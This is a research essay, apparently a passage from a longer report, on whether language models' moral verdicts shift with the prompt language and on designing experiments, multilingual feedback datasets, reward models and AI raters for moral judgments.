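*Comparing AI and human moral reasoning* (2026) compares the answers of ChatGPT and Claude with those of 1,675 Persian–English bilinguals from earlier experiments. The comparison can't show whether a change of language alters the models' verdicts, because the researchers do not say which language they prompted the models in or divide the models' answers by language. They used the original wording of the human questionnaires, but the questionnaires existed in more than one language.

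Both models refused to push the stranger. When the choices were to push the stranger, divert the trolley or do nothing, both chose to divert it. If a model declined to answer, the researchers told it to pick one of the options, so the published answers don't show whether it had first declined.

On the footbridge dilemma, 37% of people accepted pushing in Persian and 35% in English, so this group did not show the usual effect. The share willing to lie on a CV fell slightly, from 22% to 19%, and the share who would keep money from a lost wallet rose slightly, from 14% to 18%. The only everyday case that changed much was meeting a judge socially to win a court case, which 35% would do when asked in Persian and 48% when asked in English. A model with identical footbridge verdicts in Persian and English would have matched these people quite well. Researchers need to find the effect in people who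 read the same stories in the same two languages before treating a model's stable verdicts as unlike human ones.

The study also includes four versions of a hospital story that could be used for a better test because, like the CNI model's stories, they vary the consequences and the demands of moral norms separately. In all four, the hospital director's son has COVID-19. In two, the director can take him off a ventilator, either to save five patients or to spare them a painful lung inflammation. In the other two, the director can save his son's life by transferring him to a better hospital, but this would infect nurses, who would either recover or die.

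ChatGPT chose to take the son off the ventilator only when this would save lives, and to transfer him only when the nurses would survive, as someone guided entirely by consequences would. Claude gave the same answers, except that it refused the transfer even when the infection would not kill the nurses. Four answers per model are too few to establish a tendency, but researchers could run many such sets in both Persian and English to test whether language changes a model's sensitivity to consequences, to norms or to neither.

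### Do the changes go in the human direction?

Other studies of language and moral judgment in models did not use matched footbridge and switch cases, but the direction of their results is still relevant. If models showed a simple version of the human effect, they would be more accepting of harm and rule-breaking in every language except their dominant one.

| Finding | Change from English | Does it fit a simple analogue? |
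|---|---|---|
| Reddit stories in Chinese | Most models condemned fewer narrators | At first sight |
| Nuclear war game in Japanese | Several models launched fewer strikes | No |
| Same game in French and Portuguese, with Alpha already winning | Claude Sonnet launched fewer strikes, Gemini Pro more | Only for Gemini Pro |
| Explanations in Hindi | More appeals to duty | No |
| Rajesh's house, most other languages | GPT-4 became stricter | No |

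The leniency that Li and colleagues found in Chinese deserves the most attention, because people also judge everyday rule-breaking more mildly in a foreign language. But in these stories the model judges who is to blame in an ordinary conflict, and the narrator is sometimes defending a rule, so a milder verdict on the narrator does not always mean that the model gave rules less weight.

The differences between models are a bigger problem for a human-like explanation. Kimi K2, Ernie and Qwen3, all from Chinese companies, became much milder in Chinese, while Claude Sonnet 4 became slightly harsher. If we assume that Chinese is Kimi's dominant language and English is Claude's, we can apply the formulas above to the share of narrators each model excused. The effect is +6.5 points for Chinese and −8.6 points for a second language, so together the two models were less lenient in their second languages,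 not more. The assumption about Kimi may be wrong, since a Chinese company can train a model mainly on English text. The two models also come from different developers and differ in much besides language.

The Japanese results count more clearly against a simple analogue of the human effect. When Alpha is already winning the war game, a nuclear strike resembles the harm-without-benefit cases in process dissociation, because Alpha does not need the strike to win. If a second language weakened resistance to harm, launches should become more common in this condition. Launches by Gemini Pro became more common in French and Portuguese but rarer in Japanese, and launches by Claude Sonnet became rarer in all three languages. Translation could still be responsible for some of these changes, but they rule out a shift toward greater acceptance of harm that appears in every model and every second language.

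The Hindi result is weaker evidence. Farid and colleagues found that the models' explanations emphasized rules and duties most in Hindi, a language in which the models performed poorly and the human effect should therefore be strong. But a model can mention duty often in its explanations and still accept more harm.

These results make it unlikely that one general tendency explains most of the differences between languages, although some models may still show a human-like effect on sacrificial dilemmas.

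### A decisive experiment

A decisive test needs several matched versions of each story. In the trolley story, pushing the stranger would save five people in one version and only five workers' tools in another. In a third version, a switch would save the five people. Process dissociation would use the two pushing versions. The switch version and a non-moral question would check for guessing and poor comprehension. *Morally Programmed LLMs Reshape Human Morality* (2026) measured people's inclinations with ten dilemmas in which harm brings a greater benefit and ten in which it does not. Those dilemmas would be a good starting point, but the experiment needs more pairs.

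Repeating one story a hundred times gives a precise result for that story but little information about others. Suppose the change between languages varies from story to story with a standard deviation of 25 percentage points. An experiment with ten stories would then have an 80% chance of detecting an average change of about 22 points. Detecting a change of 10 points, roughly the size of the human effect on the footbridge dilemma, with the same probability would take about 50 stories.

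The experiment also needs the translations, paraphrases and mixed prompt and reasoning conditions described earlier. English and Chinese are the obvious main languages, since English is dominant in some models and Chinese in others. Spanish would be a useful third because it is dominant in neither group of models and both should know it fairly well. A human-like effect would make both groups more permissive in Spanish than in their dominant language. Tests in Swahili could show how models respond in a language they know poorly.

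Baltsat, Kapitonov and Popov's undated poster, *Language-dependent Moral Basis of Large Language Models in a Trolley Dilemma*, is the nearest attempt at reversing the dominant language. They prompted two models trained mainly on Russian and one trained mainly on English, Phi-3.1, in both languages. The answers of YaGPT, one of the Russian models, correlated with human choices at 0.67 in Russian, and Phi's correlated at 0.18 in English. A test of reversal would also need the figures for YaGPT in English and Phi in Russian, which the poster omits. They also used Moral Machine cases, which have nothing equivalent to the contrast between pushing a person and pulling a switch.

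Existing English and Chinese models would be enough for a first experiment, provided that the researchers use several of each and test which language each model knows best. A more convincing experiment would take two copies of an open model that has had no preference training, and train one on preference data in English and the other on the same data translated into Chinese. The copies would then differ only in the language in which they learned what to refuse and condemn. If each became more permissive in the other's language, that would be strong evidence for a version of the rule explanation in models.

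The most informative results would be these:

| Cause | Comparison of mainly English and mainly Chinese models | D and U | Further sign |
|---|---|---|---|
| Translation artifact | Both change in the same direction in Chinese | Either may change, depending on the wording | A new translation removes the change |
| Cultural differences in the training text | Both change in the same direction in Chinese | Both scores move toward those of Chinese speakers | Verdicts follow native judgments from story to story |
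| Weak command of the language | Each answers less reliably in its weaker language | Both fall | Switch verdicts and comprehension also get worse, most of all in Swahili |
| Analogue of the foreign-language effect | Each is more permissive in the other's dominant language, and both are in Spanish | D falls and U does not rise | Switch verdicts and comprehension stay stable |

If each model rarely accepts pushing in its dominant language, random answers in the other language would also produce a reversal, so the switch verdicts and comprehension questions are still needed.

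None of the studies described here combines matched cases, several translations, a reversal of the dominant language and process dissociation. The version with two copies of one model would be especially useful to developers. If the change follows the language of the preference data, they could correct it by collecting that data in more languages. A change that follows the language of the pretraining text would be harder to remove.

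## Collecting and using moral feedback in several languages

Moral feedback collected in several languages has some of the same problems as model verdicts. Labels may differ because some raters are judging in a second language, because translation slightly changed the question, or because people in different countries disagree. If a developer pools the labels without recording where they came from, nobody can tell these causes apart.

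### Who judges, and in which language

For *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*, Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024) recruited 1,500 English-speaking participants born in 75 countries. The participants talked with 21 language models, often about their values or a controversial subject, and rated the answers from 1 to 100. Almost all the data is in English, so many participants must have been using a second language.

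*Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli and colleagues, 2025) presents Community Alignment, a dataset of 233,319 comparisons by 3,603 raters in the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India. About 66% of the comparisons are in a language other than English, against 1% in PRISM. But recruiting by country doesn't guarantee that people judge in their first language. In a related survey, Zhang and colleagues used both Hindi and English in India, where English is a second language for most of its speakers.

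Neither dataset tests verdicts on sacrificial dilemmas. The closest evidence that a rater's first language affects labels comes from work on abusive comments. *Identifying and Measuring Annotator Bias Based on Annotators' Demographic Characteristics* (2020) trained classifiers on labels from different groups of raters and found that the classifiers' performance differed significantly with the raters' first language. *Handling Bias in Toxic Speech Detection* (2022), a survey that apparently describes the same experiment, reports that labels from native English speakers produced better classifiers. But recognising an insult depends on a feel for the language, which matters less for judging a sacrificial dilemma.

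### How far second-language raters shift the result

Suppose 20% of first-language raters and 27% of second-language raters give a permissive verdict on a dilemma, and the second-language raters supply 40% of the labels. The pooled rate is then

0.6 × 20% + 0.4 × 27% = 22.8%

The bias is 2.8 percentage points, the second-language share of the labels multiplied by the 7-point gap. A 7-point gap is plausible for the footbridge dilemma, but probably too large for a dataset that also contains many cases like the switch dilemma.

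Ordinary disagreement between raters is much larger. Two first-language raters chosen at random will disagree 32% of the time, and two second-language raters 39.4% of the time. A mixed pair will disagree 36.2% of the time, only half a point more than the average of the other two, so a developer who checked agreement between raters would not notice the problem.

With five raters on one dilemma, the pooled rate has a standard error of about 19 points, so a bias of 2.8 points hardly matters. Reducing the standard error to the size of the bias would take about 225 raters. But across 1,000 similar dilemmas with five raters each, the standard error of the overall rate falls to about 0.6 points (somewhat more if a few people supply many of the labels), while the bias stays at 2.8 points.

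The bias matters most in comparisons between languages. If second-language raters supply 80% of the English labels and none of the Hindi ones, a 7-point gap between first- and second-language raters makes English look 5.6 points more permissive, even if the two populations agree completely. The bias can also change the majority label on a dilemma that divides people almost evenly. If 48% of first-language raters and 55% of second-language raters choose the permissive answer, the rate in a pool with 40% second-language raters is 50.8%, so a large panel would tend to return the opposite label from first-language raters alone. With a panel of five, the chance of a permissive majority rises only from 46% to 51%.

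The gap between Brazilians and Americans who judge in English may come entirely from differences in upbringing, and perhaps religion, rather than from language. If so, a developer who "corrects" the gap removes the Brazilian raters' views from the data.

To measure how much the language itself changes verdicts, bilingual raters can judge some dilemmas in their first language and others in their second, assigned at random. Suppose Brazilians accept a sacrifice 24% of the time in Portuguese and 27% in English, and Americans accept it 20% of the time in English. Of the 7-point gap between the two groups in English, at most 3 points come from the change of language, and the other 4 are a difference between the groups. Only the 3 points might need correcting, and a translation artifact could account for some of those.

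Letting people judge in their first language is simpler and, for moral verdicts, usually better. In a second language, rules that a person accepts may come to mind less easily and so affect the verdict less, though the verdict isn't necessarily wrong. To collect first-language verdicts, the developer needs every dilemma in every rater's language.

### Translated or locally written dilemmas

Machine translation of English data is the cheapest way to cover more languages. *Language Chain in Alignment* (2026) took 3,000 comparisons from UltraFeedback, an English dataset whose preferences came from an AI system, and used an OpenAI model to translate the prompts and both answers. The answer preferred in English was also labeled as preferred in every other language.

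Translating existing feedback into another language is mostly harmless when one of the answers being compared contains a factual mistake. With a moral dilemma, it assumes that speakers of the other language would choose the same answer, which is often what the developer wants to find out. The resulting data may look multilingual even though no speaker of the target language has judged the answers.

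Collecting judgments locally avoids this, but the dilemmas may still come from elsewhere. For UniMoral, introduced in *Are Rules Meant to be Broken?* (2025), researchers staggered recruitment across time zones to reach people in regions where each language is common. But the seed scenarios, which included Heinz and his dying wife and a son who considers ending his father's pain, came from three established psychological tests. The choice of problems therefore partly reflects an older research tradition from the United States and Europe.

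Locally written dilemmas can include conflicts that don't appear in English data, such as whether to hide from a landlord that one eats meat in order to rent a house. But verdicts on them can't be compared directly across languages. If Hindi speakers accept 60% of the acts in a Hindi set and English speakers accept 40% in an English set, the Hindi speakers may be more permissive, or the Hindi acts may be less serious.

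A dataset needs some dilemmas that every group judges and some that each group writes for itself. The shared dilemmas should include translations from Hindi and Chinese as well as English, and some cases that depend on local customs, with a short explanation. *M-RewardBench* (Gureja, Miranda and colleagues, 2024) translated a benchmark into 23 languages, then removed prompts with concepts specific to English. This makes a comparison of models fairer, but in a moral dataset the same filter could remove many of the cases on which communities disagree.

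### The answers on offer

Raters who compare two answers can express a moral view only if the answers differ on it. Zhang and colleagues tested this with 60 everyday requests for things like travel advice and writing help. They asked 15,000 people in the five countries to choose between answers written to express different values, and then had 21 models answer the same requests. People's choices varied widely within every country. The models' English answers mostly favoured secular values and self-expression, and matched only 41% of the human preferences.

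Drawing several answers from one model did not help much. On average across models, a set of four answers included at least one with traditional values 15% of the time, and at least one that put security first 30% of the time. When Zhang and colleagues asked for four answers that "represent diverse values", these figures rose to 60% and 53%.

The lack of variety also affected training. On the original PRISM answers, four common methods could barely shift a model toward any of the values tested. With more varied answers, the methods that retrained the model produced answers that an AI judge preferred to the original model's about 70% to 90% of the time. The same judge had chosen the preferred answers used in training, so this shows that a model can learn such preferences, but not that people were happier with it.

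If both answers to a moral dilemma advise against pushing the stranger, someone who would push can only pick the better-written one. Translating the pair into Hindi does not remove this limitation. Each pair should contain one answer that permits the act and one that forbids it, similar in length and quality, or the developer should ask for the verdict separately.

### What to record

Several datasets record more about their raters than nationality. *In the Eye of the Beholder* (2026) reports the first language of its 21 raters, the age at which they learned English (7.7 on average), and how well they read and wrote it. The raters judged whether one statement follows from another; they did not answer moral questions. People this fluent would probably show a smaller foreign-language effect than classroom learners, although the Italian studies suggest that learning a language early doesn't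 remove the effect.

Self-ratings of language skill are easy to collect but vary from person to person. *Rethinking Annotation* (2022), which studied language learners as raters on tasks unrelated to morality, also gave participants a 15-question test before and after the task. *Histoires Morales* (2025), a French dataset about morality, asked raters for their native language and a certificate in their first foreign language. Most were native French speakers, and all had native or at least upper-intermediate English.

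Researchers who collect moral judgments should also record whether people understood the text. In *D3CODE* (2024), a study of offensive language, 4,309 people each rated 40 messages and could answer "I do not understand this message". The researchers removed anyone who failed one of five obvious control questions. They also gave half of the participants a definition of extremely offensive language and let the others use their own. A moral dataset could define "permissible" for half of its participants, to see how much of a difference between languages comes from how people understand the word.

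### A simple model of the labels

With this information, a developer can model the labels instead of just averaging them. The odds of a permissive verdict are p / (1 − p), where p is the probability of one, and the log-odds are the natural logarithm of that ratio. For dilemma i in language l, the model is

log-odds of a permissive verdict = aᵢ + bₗ + cᵢₗ

The item term aᵢ describes how acceptable the sacrifice seems in general. The language term bₗ makes every verdict in a language more permissive or more severe. The item-by-language term cᵢₗ covers what is left, such as a dilemma that Hindi speakers judge unusually severely. By convention, the language terms average zero across languages, and the item-by-language terms average zero within each language and within each dilemma.

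Here are two invented ways in which Hindi labels could differ from English ones:

| Dilemma | English | Hindi, more permissive throughout | Hindi, different on one dilemma |
|---|---|---|---|
| Push the stranger | 20% | 27% | 27% |
| Take an old man off a ventilator to save younger patients | 50% | 60% | 31% |
| Divert the trolley | 80% | 86% | 86% |

In the third column, the log-odds are about 0.4 higher in Hindi than in English for every dilemma. The percentages rise by different amounts because the same change in log-odds moves a percentage most when it is near 50%. Subtracting 0.4 from the Hindi log-odds gives the English rates, so a language term fully describes the difference.

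In the last column, two dilemmas move up by about 0.4 and the ventilator case moves down by 0.8, so the average shift is almost zero. Correcting for that average would change almost nothing, even though most Hindi speakers reject a sacrifice that divides English speakers evenly. No adjustment for general severity can show which verdict the model should learn. The developer needs enough judgments from native speakers to confirm the difference, and then has to decide whose judgments the model should learn from.

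The model also shows why a single correction for second-language raters would be a mistake. If reading in a second language raises acceptance of pushing from 20% to 27%, the same shift in log-odds would raise acceptance of diverting the trolley from 80% to 86%. But people's actual verdicts on diverting the trolley hardly change, so a correction has to depend on the type of dilemma.

Research on offensive speech has already used models of this kind. *When Do Annotator Demographics Matter?* (2023) modelled ratings with a term for each comment and terms for the rater's gender, age, race and education. Sachdeva, Barreto and colleagues (2022), in *Assessing Annotator Identity Sensitivity via Item Response Theory*, applied a related method from educational testing to hate speech. The statistical problem is much the same for moral dilemmas, which neither paper studied.

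Estimating item-by-language terms takes many labels. To distinguish 40% from 60% on one dilemma with 80% power, a researcher needs about 95 raters in each language. *D3CODE* has at least three raters per region for each message, and with three raters a rate near 50% has a standard error of 29 percentage points. Community Alignment has 2,582 prompts with at least ten raters each, which is rare, but ten raters are still too few for a reliable estimate on a single prompt. Researchers can use data like this to estimate how much the differences between languages vary overall, but not to identify reliably which items they affect.

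Both kinds of difference seem to occur in models' own verdicts. Li and colleagues found mostly changes in severity between English and Chinese. Farid and colleagues analysed 264,897 verdicts on translated dilemmas and found that wording associated with loyalty went with permissive verdicts in Hindi but with prohibitive ones in English, Russian and Chinese. A general difference in severity couldn't produce that reversal, but the reversal may exaggerate the moral difference because they measured the wording with translated dictionaries.

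### Combining the labels

A majority vote discards most of the information about how much raters agree. A dilemma on which 51% accept the sacrifice gets the same label as one on which 95% do, though a small language effect can reverse the majority only on the first. It is better to keep every label and train on the proportions, or at least to mark the dilemmas on which raters split.

Anyone combining the labels must also choose how much weight each language gets. If English supplies 80% of the labels and 20% of those are permissive, while Hindi supplies the rest and 60% of those are permissive, simple pooling gives a permissive rate of 28%. Equal weight for each language gives 40%, and weighting by number of speakers would give a third answer. Pooling gives more weight to the moral views of whichever language group the recruitment budget bought more labels from.

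### Reward models across languages

Developers often use the labels to train a reward model. Gureja and colleagues tested 25 systems that can serve as reward models on about 2,870 comparisons, mostly in 23 languages besides English. Language models prompted to act as judges chose the better answer about 3% less often in these languages than in English, on average. For reward models trained to output a score, and for models trained directly on preferences, the drop was more than 8%. One trained reward model was right on 75% of the comparisons in Spanish but only 61% in Hindi.

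The comparisons covered chat, safety, reasoning and translation, but not moral verdicts. For everything except translation, the correct choice came from the English original. The fall in accuracy therefore shows weaker performance, not a failure to follow local values. Gureja and colleagues also found that better translations improved the scores, so some of the loss comes from how the test was translated.

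Accuracy can also hide differences in how models score equivalent texts in different languages. Zhou, Resck and colleagues (2026), in *Lower-Resource, Higher Scores*, used the same benchmark to compare such scores from four reward models and four prompted judges. The judges' average scores differed between languages by up to about half a point on a five-point scale. Hindi, Hebrew and Arabic tended to get the highest scores, and English, French and Italian the lowest. For the reward models, languages with a smaller share of web text tended to get higher average scores (rank correlation −0.81).

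A reward model that adds the same bonus to two answers can still rank them correctly, because the bonus cancels when their scores are compared. The bonus matters when a developer accepts every answer above a fixed score. One reward model picked the better answer 93% of the time in English and 87% in Ukrainian, but 23% of English answers and 67% of Ukrainian ones passed the same threshold.

One example used the loaded question of why free speech leads to hate speech. In both English and Ukrainian, the reward model correctly gave the higher score to an answer that challenged the premise. But the worse answer scored −4.51 in English and 3.57 in Ukrainian, so the filter removed it only in English.

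Zhou and colleagues then gave each language its own threshold, which is equivalent to correcting a language term. This reduced the gap in acceptance rates by 60.9% on average. Part of what remained was a difference between languages that varied from item to item, which made up 18.8% of the variance in the centred scores. Each text had only one translation per language, so this share must include translation errors. Zhou and colleagues say that professional human translators translated the benchmark, whereas Gureja and colleagues say they used Google Translate and had people check the results.

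Using a separate threshold for each language also requires identifying the language correctly. When Zhou and colleagues put Hindi text inside an English frame, a standard tool labelled 44% of the prompts as English, and acceptance rose from 50% to 75%.

These language terms describe how generously answers in each language are scored, whatever their verdict, which is different from moral permissiveness. Adding a point to every Hindi answer doesn't change which verdict on the footbridge dilemma a reward model scores highest, but adding a point only to Hindi answers that approve of pushing can change it. Testing for this second effect requires both permissive and prohibiting answers to the same dilemma in every language, which neither study included.

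The bonus doesn't always favour languages with less text. *Evaluating and Improving Cultural Awareness of Reward Models for LLM Alignment* (2025) found that two of the reward models were biased towards English when only the answer was translated and the prompt stayed in its original language. Zhou and colleagues translated both the prompt and the answer, so the results don't necessarily conflict. The questions in the 2025 study were about cultural knowledge, not moral verdicts.

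### Does preference training in English carry over?

Developers could save a great deal of work if preferences learned in English applied in other languages, but they rarely disclose enough to show whether this is already happening. *Implicit Cross-Lingual Rewarding for Efficient Multilingual Preference Alignment* (2025) uses an openly documented model trained on English preferences because it was unclear whether most other models had also learned from preferences in other languages.

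*Aligning LLMs with Domain Invariant Reward Models* (2025) tests reward models trained on English preferences from three Reddit forums directly on machine-translated comparisons in Korean, Thai and Chinese. The models picked the preferred answer 57% to 68% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. On the legal-advice forum, the closest of the three to a moral question, they scored 60% to 63%, against 57% to 60% for the base language model. Some of what they learned from English preferences carried over, but not enough to replace local judgments.

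During training, a model can also learn to treat the language of an answer as a sign of its quality. *CroCo* (2026) used preferred and rejected answers in different languages and varied the language of the prompt. When the prompt was in the language of the rejected answer, the model's performance fell in six of seven languages, by up to 4.7 points in French. The tests measured general ability, not moral judgment.

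Another method, which *Language Chain in Alignment* used for comparison, aims to make the model reply in the user's language by always treating the answer in that language as preferred and the English one as rejected. But if the Hindi answer to a dilemma permits the act and the English one prohibits it, the training also rewards the permissive verdict, only because it is in Hindi. Both answers in a moral comparison should therefore be in the same language.

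### AI raters

Where native raters are scarce, an obvious way to get labels is to use an AI rater, a language model that judges answers in place of a person. Fu and Liu (2025), in *How Reliable is Multilingual LLM-as-a-Judge?*, gave five models from 2024 or earlier the same correct answers in up to 25 languages and asked whether they were right. The tasks included reading comprehension, mathematics, summaries and translation, but no moral questions. Agreement between a model's verdicts in different languages averaged only about 0.3 on Fleiss' kappa, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance.

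That average makes some of the models look less consistent than they were. The measure is

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

If a model accepts nearly every answer, the agreement expected by chance between its verdicts in two languages is close to 1. On reading comprehension, GPT-3.5 accepted 98% of the answers and had a kappa of 0.14, which implies that its verdicts in two languages matched about 96% of the time. On translation, Llama 3.3 accepted 54% and had almost the same kappa, but its verdicts matched only about 58% of the time. Studies of moral verdicts should report raw agreement alongside kappa.

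*Who Pays More for Safety?* (2026) found, more encouragingly, that an AI rater agreed with native speakers about equally well in English, Korean and Chinese, with kappas of 0.66, 0.63 and 0.65. But only one person per language took part, each judging about 100 pairs of answers, and the test did not include a language with as little training text as Swahili. Even an AI rater that ranks answers well within each language can apply a different threshold in each, as the reward models did.

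Other studies check the AI rater less carefully. *Challenges and Recommendations for LLM-as-a-Judge in Multilingual Settings and for Low-Resource Languages* (2026) describes an evaluation of Arabic answers that relied on GPT-4's roughly 85% agreement with people in English and compared none of its Arabic judgments with human ones. Translated test data may also have a recognisable style that affects AI raters' judgments. *Mitigating Translationese Bias in Multilingual LLM-as-a-Judge via Disentangled Information Bottleneck* (2026) treats this effect as a bias and trains a judge to reduce it.

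Newer AI raters cover more languages, but human checks on them are often limited. *mR3* (Anugraha et al., 2025) presents a rater trained on 72 languages, and 20 people checked its work in 12 languages. *MENLO* (Whitehouse, Ruder et al., 2025) collected 6,423 human comparisons in 47 language varieties, or about 137 per variety. The human raters agreed well with one another, and the AI raters trained on the data improved but still differed from people. However, the human raters were judging how native-like an answer was, which is probably much less divisive than whether someone may be killed to save five others.

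An AI rater that supplies moral labels may also share the flaws of the model in training. If both become more lenient in Chinese for the same reason, they will agree and the developer will not notice the problem. AI raters are more useful for finding dilemmas that get different verdicts in different languages, so that native speakers can judge those first.

### One verdict in every language, or local variation?

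Suppose the translations are accurate, the model understands both languages, and Hindi speakers still judge a dilemma differently from English speakers. A developer can train the model to give the same verdict in both languages or to match the verdicts of each language's speakers.

One argument for giving the same verdict in every language is that the dilemma is the same. A bilingual doctor who describes a patient in Hindi and then in English has changed nothing that bears on whether the patient should live. Different verdicts would also treat two people in the same hospital differently because of the language they typed in, and would let users switch languages until they got the answer they wanted. Fu and Liu say that a judge's decisions should depend on an answer's content and not its language, although they had tasks with correct answers in mind.

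The usual objection to giving one verdict in every language is that it will in practice be the verdict of English speakers, who supply most of the data. This is a serious objection to how developers might choose the verdict, but it doesn't show that verdicts should differ between languages. Developers could give each language equal weight, or have the model explain the disagreement in every language when people are deeply divided. Consistency has no value if the shared verdict is wrong.

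Supporters of local variation can reply that the dilemma isn't always the same from one community to another. Whether a remark is an insult, or whether a son has abandoned his parents, depends partly on what people around him expect. A model that applies American expectations to an Indian family gets the situation wrong. Even when the facts are clear, a community may reasonably object to a foreign company deciding its moral questions.

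However, language is a poor guide to those expectations. Many countries share a language, and a migrant may type in the language of a country they left decades ago. Zhang and colleagues found that the broad values they measured explained little of the difference between countries on everyday requests, while people within each country varied widely. A model that followed the majority view in each language would still contradict the views of many users, and in some places it would also repeat the majority's hostility to a minority.

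The two positions are fairly close, since a model could apply the same standards in every language and still respond to local facts by taking them from what the user says about the situation. If the relevant custom or law is unclear, it can ask. This seems the best default for sacrificial dilemmas, where local convention has little bearing on what the act is. For manners and family obligations, the language can be a reasonable first clue about the setting, but the model should rely on better information if the user gives it.

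### A checklist for a dataset

- Have people judge in their first language where possible, and record their first language, tested proficiency and where they grew up.
- If some raters must use a second language, randomly assign bilingual raters to judge in each of their languages, so that the effect of language can be separated from differences between populations.
- Combine shared dilemmas, translated in more than one direction, with locally written ones.
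- Check the translations and include at least two wordings in every language.
- Offer both a permissive and a prohibiting answer, in the same language and of similar quality.
- Add comprehension questions, and keep refusals and "I don't understand" separate from "no".
- Publish individual labels, and collect about 100 per language for any dilemma on which a difference between languages would change the training target.
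- Estimate general severity separately from differences on particular dilemmas.
- Test reward models and AI raters against native moral judgments in each language, and compare their scores as well as their rankings.
- State how much weight each language gets, and whether the model should give one verdict or follow local judgments.
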